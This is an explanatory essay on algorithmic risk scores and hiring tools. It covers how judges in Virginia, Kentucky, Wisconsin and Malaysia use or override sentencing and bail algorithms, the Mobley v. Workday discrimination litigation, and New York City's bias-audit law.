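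In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged the prison service's use of psychological and risk tools that nobody had shown to be valid for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected his constitutional claims but held that the service had broken its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The service had known of the concern for years and hadn't done the research. Wisconsin's court told judges to be careful with a tool that nobody had validated for the state, whereas Canada's court put the burden on the public body that had chosen the tools and could test them much more easily than any judge or prisoner.

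COMPAS is still used for purposes closer to its original one. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 report, examines how well it works at a New Mexico jail that had last validated it in 2020. According to the report, continual revalidation is necessary because jails and their populations change.

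## Judges who may overrule the score: evidence from Virginia, Kentucky and Wisconsin

The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges see COMPAS scores partly because a judge can always disagree with one. Whether the sentence therefore remains a human decision depends on how judges use that power. If they always follow the software's suggestion, the power is a formality. But rejecting suggestions often doesn't show good judgement either, since a judge may do so for bad reasons or none.

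Most of the evidence concerns bail, which has a narrower purpose than sentencing. A bail judge sets the conditions for releasing a defendant before trial, to make sure that he comes to court and doesn't endanger the public. A sentencing judge also has to consider how blameworthy the offender is. A prediction of future behaviour therefore covers most of what matters at a bail hearing but only part of what matters at sentencing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on both and concluded that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects. Some of the changes were large, but they cancelled each other out in Virginia and faded in Kentucky.

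### Virginia's tick box

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, it set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and it chose a risk score to pick them. The state began using the score statewide in July 2002 and revised it in 2013. The score applied to people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud who had no violent convictions and for whom the state's guidelines recommended jail or prison.

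A probation officer or prosecutor filled in a worksheet that gave points for factors such as earlier imprisonment, employment, marital status and gender. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more earlier spells in jail or prison added only nine. If the total fell below a cut-off, the form's cover page had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". Judges had to justify in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, but for a low-risk offender both the usual sentence and the alternative counted as within them, so a judge could follow or ignore the tick without explaining why.

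Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied sentences from the two years before the tool was introduced and the two years after. They first compared offenders just below the cut-off with those just above it, who should have been alike in most other ways. In an earlier version of the paper (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019), they reported that offenders who narrowly qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation clearly influenced judges, though they followed it in only 44% of cases.

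The second comparison was between offenders who were eligible for a score and those who weren't, before and after July 2002. In the published article's appendix, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the tool raised the chance of incarceration by about 1 percentage point and the chance of a new felony conviction within three years by about 0.8 points, though neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. The state used the score only to recommend leniency, yet imprisonment didn't fall, probably because judges treated the absence of a recommendation as a warning. In the 2019 version, Stevenson and Doleac report that sentences became about 7% shorter for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted scores and about 10% longer for the fifth with the highest.

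The score gave judges little information. If one of two offenders was later convicted of another felony and the other wasn't, the first had the higher score about 58% of the time, compared with the 50% that guessing would achieve. A more complicated model that Stevenson and Doleac built, using more data and the offender's race, reached only 59%. They think this is partly because low-level nonviolent offenders are so similar to one another. The form also gave judges only a score for ranking offenders, not the likelihood that each would reoffend.

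In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of Virginia's judges always or almost always considered the score, and 38% relied mainly on their own experience. One judge remarked, "I also don't go to psychics". The score predicted reoffending so weakly that a judge who ignored it lost little information. But two similar offenders could get different sentences depending on whether their judge trusted the tool.

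### Whom the judges spared

The judges' departures from the tool followed a pattern. The table uses figures from the appendix for people scored in fiscal years 2003 and 2004. It adjusts for the risk score, the guidelines' recommended sentence, the judge and other factors.

| Defendant | Length of sentence compared with other defendants |
|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
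| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 13% longer |

Leniency towards the young fits a long tradition of treating them as less culpable. The worksheet counted their youth against them, but judges' discretion protected them from most of the effect. According to the 2019 version, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants after the tool arrived. It would have risen by about 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

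Virginia's risk worksheet left out race, but white defendants were still 11 percentage points more likely to get a low-risk rating than black defendants with the same recommended sentence. Judges also gave black defendants longer sentences than white defendants with the same score. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the tool widened the racial gap across the state, since judges were already sentencing unequally without it. In the 2019 version of their paper, however, the gap widened in the courts where the tool had the most influence.

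Judges may also respond to a score differently depending on a defendant's wealth. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* summarises a 2020 experiment in which risk information led judges to give relatively poor defendants harsher sentences but had no such effect for affluent ones. The experiment measured how adding the score changed sentences, so its result doesn't contradict the shorter sentences for unemployed people in Virginia.

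The published article concludes that if judges had strictly followed the tool, fewer people would have been incarcerated but young people would have received longer sentences. The effect on incarceration depends on what counts as following the tool. In one simulation in the appendix, every low-risk offender avoids jail and prison, and the incarceration rate falls by 19 percentage points. In another, low-risk offenders who were facing prison get a year in jail instead, and the rate falls by only 7 points. A third also gives each high-risk offender the average sentence for people with the same score and recommended sentence, and the rate rises by about 5 points. A state that let the algorithm decide would still need someone to choose the sentence for each score.

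In Virginia, lawyers rather than judges sometimes made the decision to depart from the recommendation. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors could see the score while they negotiated. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer might agree on jail for a low-risk offender before the judge saw the form. The judge still had to approve the sentence, but the reasons for it would come from a private negotiation.

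### A recommendation as cover

Kentucky has used pretrial risk scores since 1976. In the version in force from March 2011 to July 2013, 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*. Judges could already see the score when a law that took effect in June 2011 required them to consider it. The law also recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without cash bail, which is money a defendant must put up to leave jail. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article from the Kentucky Law Journal, explains that judges could override the recommendation but had to give a reason.

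Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this June 2011 change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. The formula behind the score stayed the same, and high-risk defendants could serve as a comparison group because they got no new recommendation. Decisions not to set cash bail rose by 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

Part of that rise could have come from judges who had never looked at the scores until the law made them. Albright estimates that judges were already using risk levels in about 80% of cases, although the Kentucky Law Journal article says many judges had chosen not to use the tool. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright attributes a 30% to 40% rise to the recommendation alone, for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Albright also checked people accused of misdemeanours who had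 no risk factors. Any judge could see without a score that they were low-risk, yet decisions not to set cash bail rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

Albright argues that the recommendation changed who would take the blame. People can see a judge's mistake when she releases someone who then commits a serious crime, but they don't find out when she keeps someone in jail who would have behaved well. A recommendation to release reduces the blame she takes for the first kind of mistake, because some of it goes to whoever designed the recommendation.

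In 2001 Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders, which could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence. Sentences for rape nevertheless became about 24% shorter, according to the 2019 version of a paper by Stevenson and Doleac. They think low scores gave judges political cover for leniency, and several Virginia judges told them much the same thing.

Another possible explanation for Kentucky is that some judges followed the recommendation to avoid having to give a reason, which the law required if they set cash bail against it. Either way, many judges changed their decisions without learning anything new about the defendants. The result may well have been good, since fewer people had to find money to get out of jail. But it is hard to call those decisions independent judgement, and if one had gone badly wrong, the judge could have blamed the recommendation, while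 its designers could have replied that the judge was free to reject it.

The effect also wore off. Megan Stevenson, who had studied the law separately, told The Intercept (2020) that judges were "going back to their prior ways". By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared. The Intercept also reported that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring them, so the duty to give a reason seems to have had little effect.

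The Intercept describes a 2019 study, apparently Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, which found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail if the defendant was black. Prejudice and geography are both possible causes. Stevenson and Doleac note that racial disparities in such bail studies grew largely because some regions took up the tools more than others.

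To see how geography could do this, suppose that judges in one county follow the recommendation 80% of the time and judges in another follow it 40% of the time. The first county has 90 white and 10 black defendants, and the second has 50 of each. About 66% of the white defendants and 47% of the black defendants will avoid cash bail, even though no judge treats the two groups differently. Black defendants are worse off whatever the cause. But if the cause is geography, disciplining individual judges for bias won't help, and the state has to get its courts to follow the same practice.

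### Whether the judge or the tool is more accurate

The accuracy of bail decisions is difficult to measure because when someone who can't pay stays in jail, nobody learns how he would have behaved outside. In Wisconsin, the statistician Kosuke Imai and colleagues dealt with this through a randomised trial, in which chance determined whether the judge received a recommendation in each case. They describe the method in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024).

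A made-up example shows why randomisation helps. Suppose there are 1,000 cases with a recommendation and 1,000 without, and the judge sets no cash bail for 700 people in each group. Without the recommendation, 560 of those 700 behave well and 140 don't. With it, 580 behave well and 120 don't. We don't know how many people in each group would have behaved well if nobody had had to pay bail, but because the groups are random, that number, *N*, should be about the same in both. The judge has then set unnecessary bail for *N* − 560 people without the recommendation and *N* − 580 with it. The recommendation has prevented 20 unnecessary bail orders and 20 mistaken releases, and we can calculate this without knowing *N*.

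In the real trial, the recommendations didn't make the judge's decisions about cash bail any more accurate. The judge may have ignored the advice, or following it may have worsened as many decisions as it improved. Imai and colleagues also compared the judge with the tool acting alone, which is harder because the tool would have spared some people whom the judge made pay. They found that replacing the judge with the tool would have made the decisions less accurate.

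Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most did no better than if they had picked cases to override at random. The judges had information that the algorithm lacked, including details of the current charges and the defendant's mental health, according to the NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. They detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

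The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found that these judges were less likely to overreact to highly salient events. One of these judges would produce a result like Wisconsin's, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. They also concern different tools and courts. Angelova and colleagues had no randomised trial of the advice and had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so their results depend more on assumptions.

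If they are right, a general power to override the algorithm makes bail decisions worse on average, but removing it would also stop the few judges who use it well. A court could try to identify those judges by tracking the outcomes of each judge's overrides and showing her the results. At present a judge may never learn that her hunches don't predict risk, because she can't see how the people she detains would have behaved if released.

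### Malaysia's proposed sentences

Malaysian courts have gone further than the American ones by using software that proposes the sentence itself. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian criminal justice* (2026) reports that a magistrate's court in Kota Kinabalu, Sabah, first used the system in February 2020. Sarawak Information Systems developed it with the judiciary, and it is sometimes called AICOS (Artificial Intelligence in Court System). In July 2021 the Federal Court's registrar announced that courts in Peninsular Malaysia would begin using a similar tool. A judge there enters facts such as the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record, and the quantity of any drugs. The software recommends a sentencing range based on past sentences in comparable cases.

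This software imitates earlier judges, whereas Virginia's predicts reoffending. If those judges were too harsh on people without jobs, its recommendations will tend to be too harsh as well. SoyaCincau's *AI is already being tested in Malaysian courts* (2022) reports that the developer removed race from the algorithm to prevent bias, but nationality and occupation can still stand in for it. The original training data covered only 2014 to 2019. If the developer later adds sentences that judges based on the software's advice, the software will be trained partly on its own recommendations.

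BusinessLIVE's *Robojudges push alarm buttons in Malaysia* (2022) cites an analysis by the Khazanah Research Institute, a think tank, which found that judges in Sabah and Sarawak followed the sentencing system's recommendation in a third of cases, all of which involved rape or drug possession. The Oxford Institute describes cases in which courts went above the system's proposal. In *Denis v Public Prosecutor* (2020), the system suggested ten months in prison for a man who had 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The magistrate gave him twelve as a message to other offenders, and the High Court then reduced the sentence without explaining why. In another case, the system proposed a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit for an assault, and the court imposed 1,800.

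Because AICOS proposes a specific sentence, anyone can see how far a judge has moved from it. In *Denis*, a higher court could ask whether deterrence justified two extra months. Loomis had no such figure to compare his sentence with. But a proposed sentence can become the normal one. In 2025 the High Court in Sandakan upheld a ten-month sentence, matching the system's recommendation, for a man with 0.07 grams of methamphetamine, seven times the amount in *Denis*. When the defendant argued that the recommendation was excessive, the court answered that the magistrate had applied the right principles, which doesn't explain why the software arrived at ten months.

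### Mercy and other reasons to depart

Defenders of judicial discretion can reply that accuracy isn't the only reason to have a human judge. This reply is weak for bail, where the judge's job is mostly to predict the defendant's behaviour, but much stronger for sentencing. A judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old with a high risk score may agree that he is likely to reoffend but think he deserves a lighter punishment. Stevenson and Doleac argue that researchers who treat such decisions as bad predictions have probably overestimated how many mistakes judges make.

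The Malaysian lawyer Hamid Ismail, quoted by SoyaCincau, makes a similar objection to AICOS. He says judges consider mitigating factors and use discretion, which AI cannot do. This is only partly right, because a programmer can tell software to subtract six months for youth or a guilty plea. But she can't list every circumstance that might call for mercy, and a judge can respond to one that nobody thought of. *Justice by Algorithm* argues that a sentence expresses condemnation only if it is the judge's own decision.

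But this reply works only for departures that a judge would be willing to justify in open court. A victim or an appeal court can argue with a reason such as "He is nineteen and easily led." Nobody would offer the defendant's race as a reason for a longer sentence, yet in Virginia black defendants got sentences about 13% longer than others with the same score. The same distinction appears in the tracking condition for meaningful human control. The judges' decisions responded to youth, which the law recognises as a reason, and also to race, which the law forbids them to consider.

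Written reasons would make it easier to tell these departures apart, though not always, because a judge can sincerely give an acceptable reason for a decision that prejudice influenced. Stevenson and Doleac could detect the racial pattern only because Virginia's sentencing commission kept records of every felony sentence, which they matched with court records to find each defendant's race. A defendant who suspects bias in his own case has no comparable evidence.

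Some disagreements between judges and the tool didn't have to be left to individual cases. Virginia added 13 points to defendants' scores for being under 30, while its judges treated youth as a reason for leniency. The state could have decided openly whether youth should count for or against a defendant. Removing age from the worksheet would have made an already weak score less accurate, but judges would no longer have had to go against the score whenever they wanted to be lenient with a teenager.

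## Mobley v. Workday: can the maker of a hiring tool be liable

A rejected job applicant often can't tell whether a person or a program turned him down, or who set the standard he failed to meet. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform of Workday, a human resources software company, and got none of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

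Rita Lin, the federal judge in California hearing the case, has held that a software company can be liable for discrimination if employers delegated part of their hiring decisions to it. Her rulings so far decide only which claims the applicants may pursue and who may join them, and no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### What the tools are alleged to do

Mobley is a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. His résumé shows that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically black college. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out his account. He would find a vacancy on a site such as LinkedIn and follow a link to Workday's platform on the employer's website. Many employers also required a personality test, which he believes people with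 depression are likely to do worse on. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. He was also rejected for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing there.

Mobley alleges that Workday's software scores, sorts, ranks and screens applicants, and that it was trained on biased data. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes one of the tools, Candidate Skills Match. The tool extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

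Workday denies that this amounts to a decision. "Our customers maintain full control of their hiring process," a spokesperson told ITPro, according to ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*. The company also told HR Dive (2026) that it doesn't train its AI recruiting tools to use or identify race, age or disability. That would not prevent a tool from favouring recent graduates, or people from certain colleges, and so excluding older or black applicants more often. Workday's website, which Mobley's complaint quotes, advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". ("Dispositioning" a candidate means settling what happens to the application, which can include rejecting it.)

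### Intent and effect

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination claim. In a disparate treatment claim, the plaintiff must prove that an employer intentionally treated people worse because of a trait such as race or age. In a disparate impact claim, the plaintiff must show that an employer's practice looks neutral but excludes one group more than another, and does not have to prove intent.

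Suppose a tool recommends 300 of 1,000 applicants under 40 but only 200 of 1,000 older ones, because it favours people who trained on recent software. The older applicants could bring a disparate impact claim even if nobody disliked older workers. The employer would then have to show that the preference was based on a reasonable factor other than age. That is easier than in a race or sex case, where the employer would have to show that the preference was related to the job and consistent with business necessity.

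The iTutorGroup case was about disparate treatment. The company hired tutors in the United States to teach students in China online. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, sued it in 2022. The agency alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that more than 200 qualified people had lost the chance of a job. One applicant had noticed when she reapplied with a later date of birth and got an interview. The company denied wrongdoing but settled in 2023 for $365,000.

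If the allegation was true, people at iTutorGroup had decided to exclude older applicants and the software carried out that decision. Intent would have been fairly easy to prove because the age limits were written in the code. Mobley has no such rule to point to. He alleges that Workday's tools produce a similar result through what they learned from data, and those tools may contain no instruction about age.

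Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination in July 2024. Mobley had argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but under the precedents Lin followed, knowing about an effect isn't the same as intending it. The Rome Statute's rule on intent is less demanding on this point. Mobley can ask to restore the claims if Workday's internal documents support them.

### Why an agent but not an employment agency

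Federal discrimination law applies to employers and employment agencies, and Workday says it is neither. Mobley's first complaint argued that Workday was an employment agency, and Lin dismissed it in January 2024. Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024) reports that Mobley had never specified whether the tools screened people by the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or both. His later complaints had to address how the tools screened people, and the case still depends on that question.

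In July 2024 Lin rejected the employment agency theory for good. The statutes define an agency as a business that regularly "procures" employees, which she read as finding candidates for an employer. Mobley had found the vacancies himself, and Workday screened him only after he applied, which didn't count as procuring under her reading.

But the same statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company becomes an agent if an employer delegates one of its traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview. Workday argued at the hearing that the phrase makes employers liable for their agents but does not make the agents themselves liable. Lin replied that the argument came too late and contradicted the wording of the law.

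She also tested it with a hypothetical case. A software company sells employers a tool that it has secretly designed to screen out everyone who attended a historically black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer that didn't know about this couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination. If the software company couldn't be liable either, nobody would be, even though the company had discriminated on purpose. This differs from the responsibility gap that Matthias and Sparrow described, because the software company has complete knowledge and control. The gap would come from the law's definition of an employer, and Lin thought Congress had closed it by including employers' agents in that definition.

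Under the ruling, an employer can still be liable for using a tool with an unjustified disparate impact, even if it didn't know how the tool worked. But suing the vendor has a practical advantage, because each company that rejected Mobley saw only one application from him, while Workday was involved in all of them.

### What counts as delegating the decision

Lin wrote that Workday's software, as Mobley describes it, was participating in the decision and "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth". She contrasted this with an employer that sorts people by birth date in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40. That employer has discriminated, but the spreadsheet's maker isn't its agent, because the spreadsheet contributed nothing to the choice. The table applies her reasoning in the 2024 and 2025 orders to several arrangements. She left the case in the last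 row for later.

| Arrangement | Who supplies the criteria | Is the vendor the employer's agent? |
|---|---|---|
| The employer filters a spreadsheet by age | Employer | No |
| Workday's platform screens people by criteria that the employer alone selected | Employer | No |
| Workday's AI rates an applicant "low" and a recruiter sees the rating | Workday, at least partly | Yes, if Mobley proves his allegations |
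| Workday's AI rejects the applicant automatically | Workday, at least partly | Yes, on the same condition |
| The AI learns whom this employer has favoured and recommends similar people | Disputed | Undecided |

The third row means that a vendor isn't protected just because a recruiter makes the final decision. Workday argued that it doesn't "recommend" anyone, apparently because its AI can't reject applicants unless the employer takes some part. Lin answered in 2025 that participating in a decision covers more than making it automatically. An officer's approval keeps Lavender and Maven outside the rules on autonomous weapons, but a hiring tool can fall within discrimination law even if a recruiter reads every application.

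It also does not matter that the work is automated. Lin relied on an older case, *Spirt*, in which a benefits administrator used mortality tables that gave men higher payments than women. The court held the administrator liable as an agent because the employer had delegated responsibility for benefits to it. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that did the same calculations. She thought that distinguishing software from human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

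The last row is the hardest. Mobley alleges that one Workday feature can detect that an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommend them less often. The preference would be the employer's, but Workday's software would have turned it into a rule without anyone at the employer stating it as a criterion. Workday says the feature only connects employers to other companies' AI. If such a tool did exist, it would be hard to call its work "rote", because the employer may not know that it has the preference, in which case it can't have instructed anyone to apply it.

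The distinction also gives vendors a reason to redesign their products. A vendor that makes customers choose every criterion and cut-off from a menu looks more like the maker of a spreadsheet. That would be an improvement if employers thought about their choices. If they kept all the default settings, the vendor would still be making most of the decisions, and a court would have to look at how customers use the menu.

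### A hundred rejections as evidence

Lin was ruling on a motion to dismiss, in which the defendant argues that the case would fail even if every alleged fact were true. The employment lawyer Bussing calls this a legal "So what?" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. To survive the motion, Mobley needed only a plausible account. For disparate impact, he had to allege a significant disparity, a specific practice, and a causal connection between them.

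Lin relied mainly on the number of rejections to assess the disparity. She compared them to one employer turning down more than 100 qualified applicants who shared Mobley's race, age group and disabilities. She thought his case was even stronger because so many different employers had rejected him.

The harder the jobs were to get, the less surprising the rejections are. If a qualified applicant has a 5% chance of passing each screening and the results are independent, the probability of 100 rejections in a row is about 0.6%. If the chance is 2%, the probability is about 13%. But the results probably weren't independent. Mobley sent out much the same work history each time, while a hundred different applicants of his race and age would vary in their work history, spelling and choice of words. Anything in his history that a screening tool scored poorly, including something unrelated to race,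 age or disability, could have counted against him repeatedly.

The rejection at 1:50 a.m. is good evidence that no person read the application, but it doesn't show whose rule the software applied. If an employer had told the platform to reject anyone without a particular certificate, the rejection would have arrived just as quickly, and Workday would not be the employer's agent. Mobley seems to recognise that his evidence is indirect. Financial Express' *'Job application rejected at 1:30 AM'* quotes him as "smelling the smoke, not necessarily seeing the fire". It was still reasonable for the court to let the case continue, because an applicant can't examine the software until a court lets him demand evidence about it.

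### The age discrimination collective

In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective for the age claim. Members of a collective action have to opt in, and certification at this stage only allows the plaintiffs to notify people who might want to join. The collective covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Under the order, this means that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result wasn't a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received the result or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

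Lin told the two sides to work out what counts as a recommendation. A "low" match easily falls outside the term, but "good" and "fair" are less clear. If only "strong" counts, an applicant whom the software rated "good" and the employer then interviewed could belong to the collective.

Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period, and that the collective might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". The true number of people is probably much smaller, because one person can send hundreds of applications and not every client uses the AI tools in hiring, as a Workday spokesman told The Spokesman-Review (*AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*).

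According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin extended the collective in July 2025 to applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, an AI product from a company Workday had bought. Workday had argued that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms. Applicants generally don't know which tools an employer had switched on, so under an August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025), an outside administrator compares the employers each person applied to with a list of Workday's AI customers.

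Workday's more serious objection was that employers use its tools differently. Lin held that the applicants shared at least one question, whether Workday's AI disadvantages people over 40, and that the court could consider differences between employers once there was more evidence. Those differences will matter then because pooled figures can mislead, as they could with race in Kentucky's bail decisions. If older people apply more often to employers whose tools recommend few applicants of any age, the pooled figures will show an age gap that no single tool produces. Mobley's experts will therefore have to compare people who applied for similar jobs.

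### The rulings of 2026

On 6 March 2026 Lin decided that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Workday had pointed out that Congress had tried and failed to amend the law to cover applicants, and that two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, had ruled against applicants. HR Dive reports that Lin was persuaded by the EEOC's longstanding view that the law does cover them. Since the collective is nationwide, someone in Chicago may be able to join a claim in California that the Seventh Circuit, which covers Chicago, would reject. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

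The March order also dismissed some claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, because the plaintiffs hadn't connected them to the state. They amended the complaint to allege that Workday designs and controls its tools at its California headquarters. On 22 June Lin allowed the claims to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, quote her as writing that Workday "is directly liable" under state law for its own regulated activities on an employer's behalf. She was describing the kind of liability the law creates, not finding that Workday had broken the law. Because that liability is direct, the plaintiffs don't first have to prove that each customer discriminated.

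Lin also allowed a disability claim by Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, after dismissing an earlier version in March. The new complaint alleges that hiring algorithms can use medical leave and gaps in employment as signs of illness. Bussing had doubted that a screening tool could work out that someone has cancer. Under the revised theory it doesn't have to, because a tool that marks people down for a year away from work would exclude many who spent that year in treatment.

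A ruling reported on 1 June may affect the outcome more than either of these. Lin's court held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the company doesn't have to hand it over. Workday defends itself publicly by saying that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. The plaintiffs can't check that claim against the protected results and will have to calculate any disparity from application records. The effect is similar to that of the trade secrecy Northpointe used to withhold the COMPAS formula. The privilege has a purpose, since a company that had to give every test to its opponents might stop testing. But it also lets a company cite its tests in public while withholding them from the people who say the product harmed them.

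In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class covering age, sex, disability and race (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). They argue that Workday used the same screening system across its customers (Duane Morris, *The Class Action Weekly Wire*). On 10 November Workday asked the court to break up the existing age collective. It argues that the workers can't show the tools were used against them in the same way (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). If Workday succeeds, each applicant might have to sue alone, and few could afford the statistical evidence.

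### The federal retreat

In 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss, citing its own guidance on algorithms and disparate impact, which it later deleted. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports.

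The order changes what federal agencies do, but a president can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main employment discrimination law, in 1991, and private plaintiffs can still sue under it or under state laws such as California's. Lin certified the age collective three weeks after the order. But plaintiffs have lost an agency that could investigate an employer before anyone sued and pay for the statisticians. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports that AARP, which represents older Americans, filed a brief defending disparate impact in February 2026.

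The order may have little practical effect on AI cases. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that even before the order, the EEOC had never sued over an employer's use of AI. iTutorGroup involved a fixed age limit, which needs no AI, though news reports often called it the agency's first AI case. The EEOC could still bring a case like that under the order, because the alleged discrimination was intentional. The order therefore leaves federal enforcement weaker against discrimination that software learned than against discrimination that a person wrote into it.

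Suing an employer individually is also difficult. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) discusses two recent decisions that show an employer can defeat such a claim without a court deciding whether the employer used AI.

### Less outrage at an algorithm

Employers also have to consider what the public will think of them. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), by the psychologist Yochanan Bigman and colleagues, reports eight experiments with more than 3,900 people in the United States, Canada and Norway. Participants read about a company where either a person or an algorithm had made hiring decisions that discriminated against women.

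People were less outraged when an algorithm, rather than a person, had discriminated, and less inclined to hold the company legally liable. Bigman and colleagues attribute this to participants being less likely to see an algorithm as motivated by prejudice. The same pattern appeared among Norwegian technology workers, so it wasn't just due to ignorance of how such systems work. But participants were more outraged if they learned that male programmers at a company known for sexism had created the algorithm, because they could then blame the programmers' prejudice.

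These were reactions to short written scenarios, and a person who has been turned down for 100 jobs may feel differently from someone reading about a stranger. The reaction makes some moral sense, since deliberate discrimination is worse than carelessness, but it makes much less sense as a view of liability, because disparate impact claims don't require a discriminatory motive.

An employer that replaces a biased recruiter with an equally biased tool might therefore face less public anger while rejecting just as many women. It would also have less to gain from fixing the tool, because Bigman and colleagues found that companies got less credit when an algorithm reduced gender inequality than when employees did. Title VII adds to the problem by allowing compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. Someone who proves disparate impact under the statute can get back pay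 and a court order to change the practice, but no compensation for distress.

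## Laws that require an audit or a human reviewer

Derek Mobley could sue only after employers had turned him down, but other laws impose duties before a tool has rejected anyone. New York City requires employers to have their hiring software audited for bias, while European law relies mostly on a person who can correct the machine. Both have to define when the machine is making the decision, and an employer that can say a person decides may escape most of the duties.

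### New York's audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* covers software that screens job candidates or employees seeking promotion. The city has enforced it since July 2023. An employer or employment agency may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer or agency must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

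The duty to have a hiring tool audited falls on the employer, not on the company that made the tool. *Auditing Work* (2024) explains that employers must hire an outside auditor every year and post the report. They can let the vendor arrange the audit. In an example from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer asks its vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives an auditor data from several customers. The auditor can't have helped build the tool or have a financial interest in the vendor or the employer. But the vendor or the employer still pays the auditor, and an auditor known for finding problems might struggle to get hired.

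The audit's main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group.

If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and the tool selects 400 of the men and 300 of the women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%. The women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of disparate impact, but New York City's law sets no minimum. Under city guidance, employers don't have to act on the result, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. An employer could therefore publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool. This would be risky, because New York State added disparate impact to its human rights law in December 2025, and a rejected woman could use the published figure as evidence.

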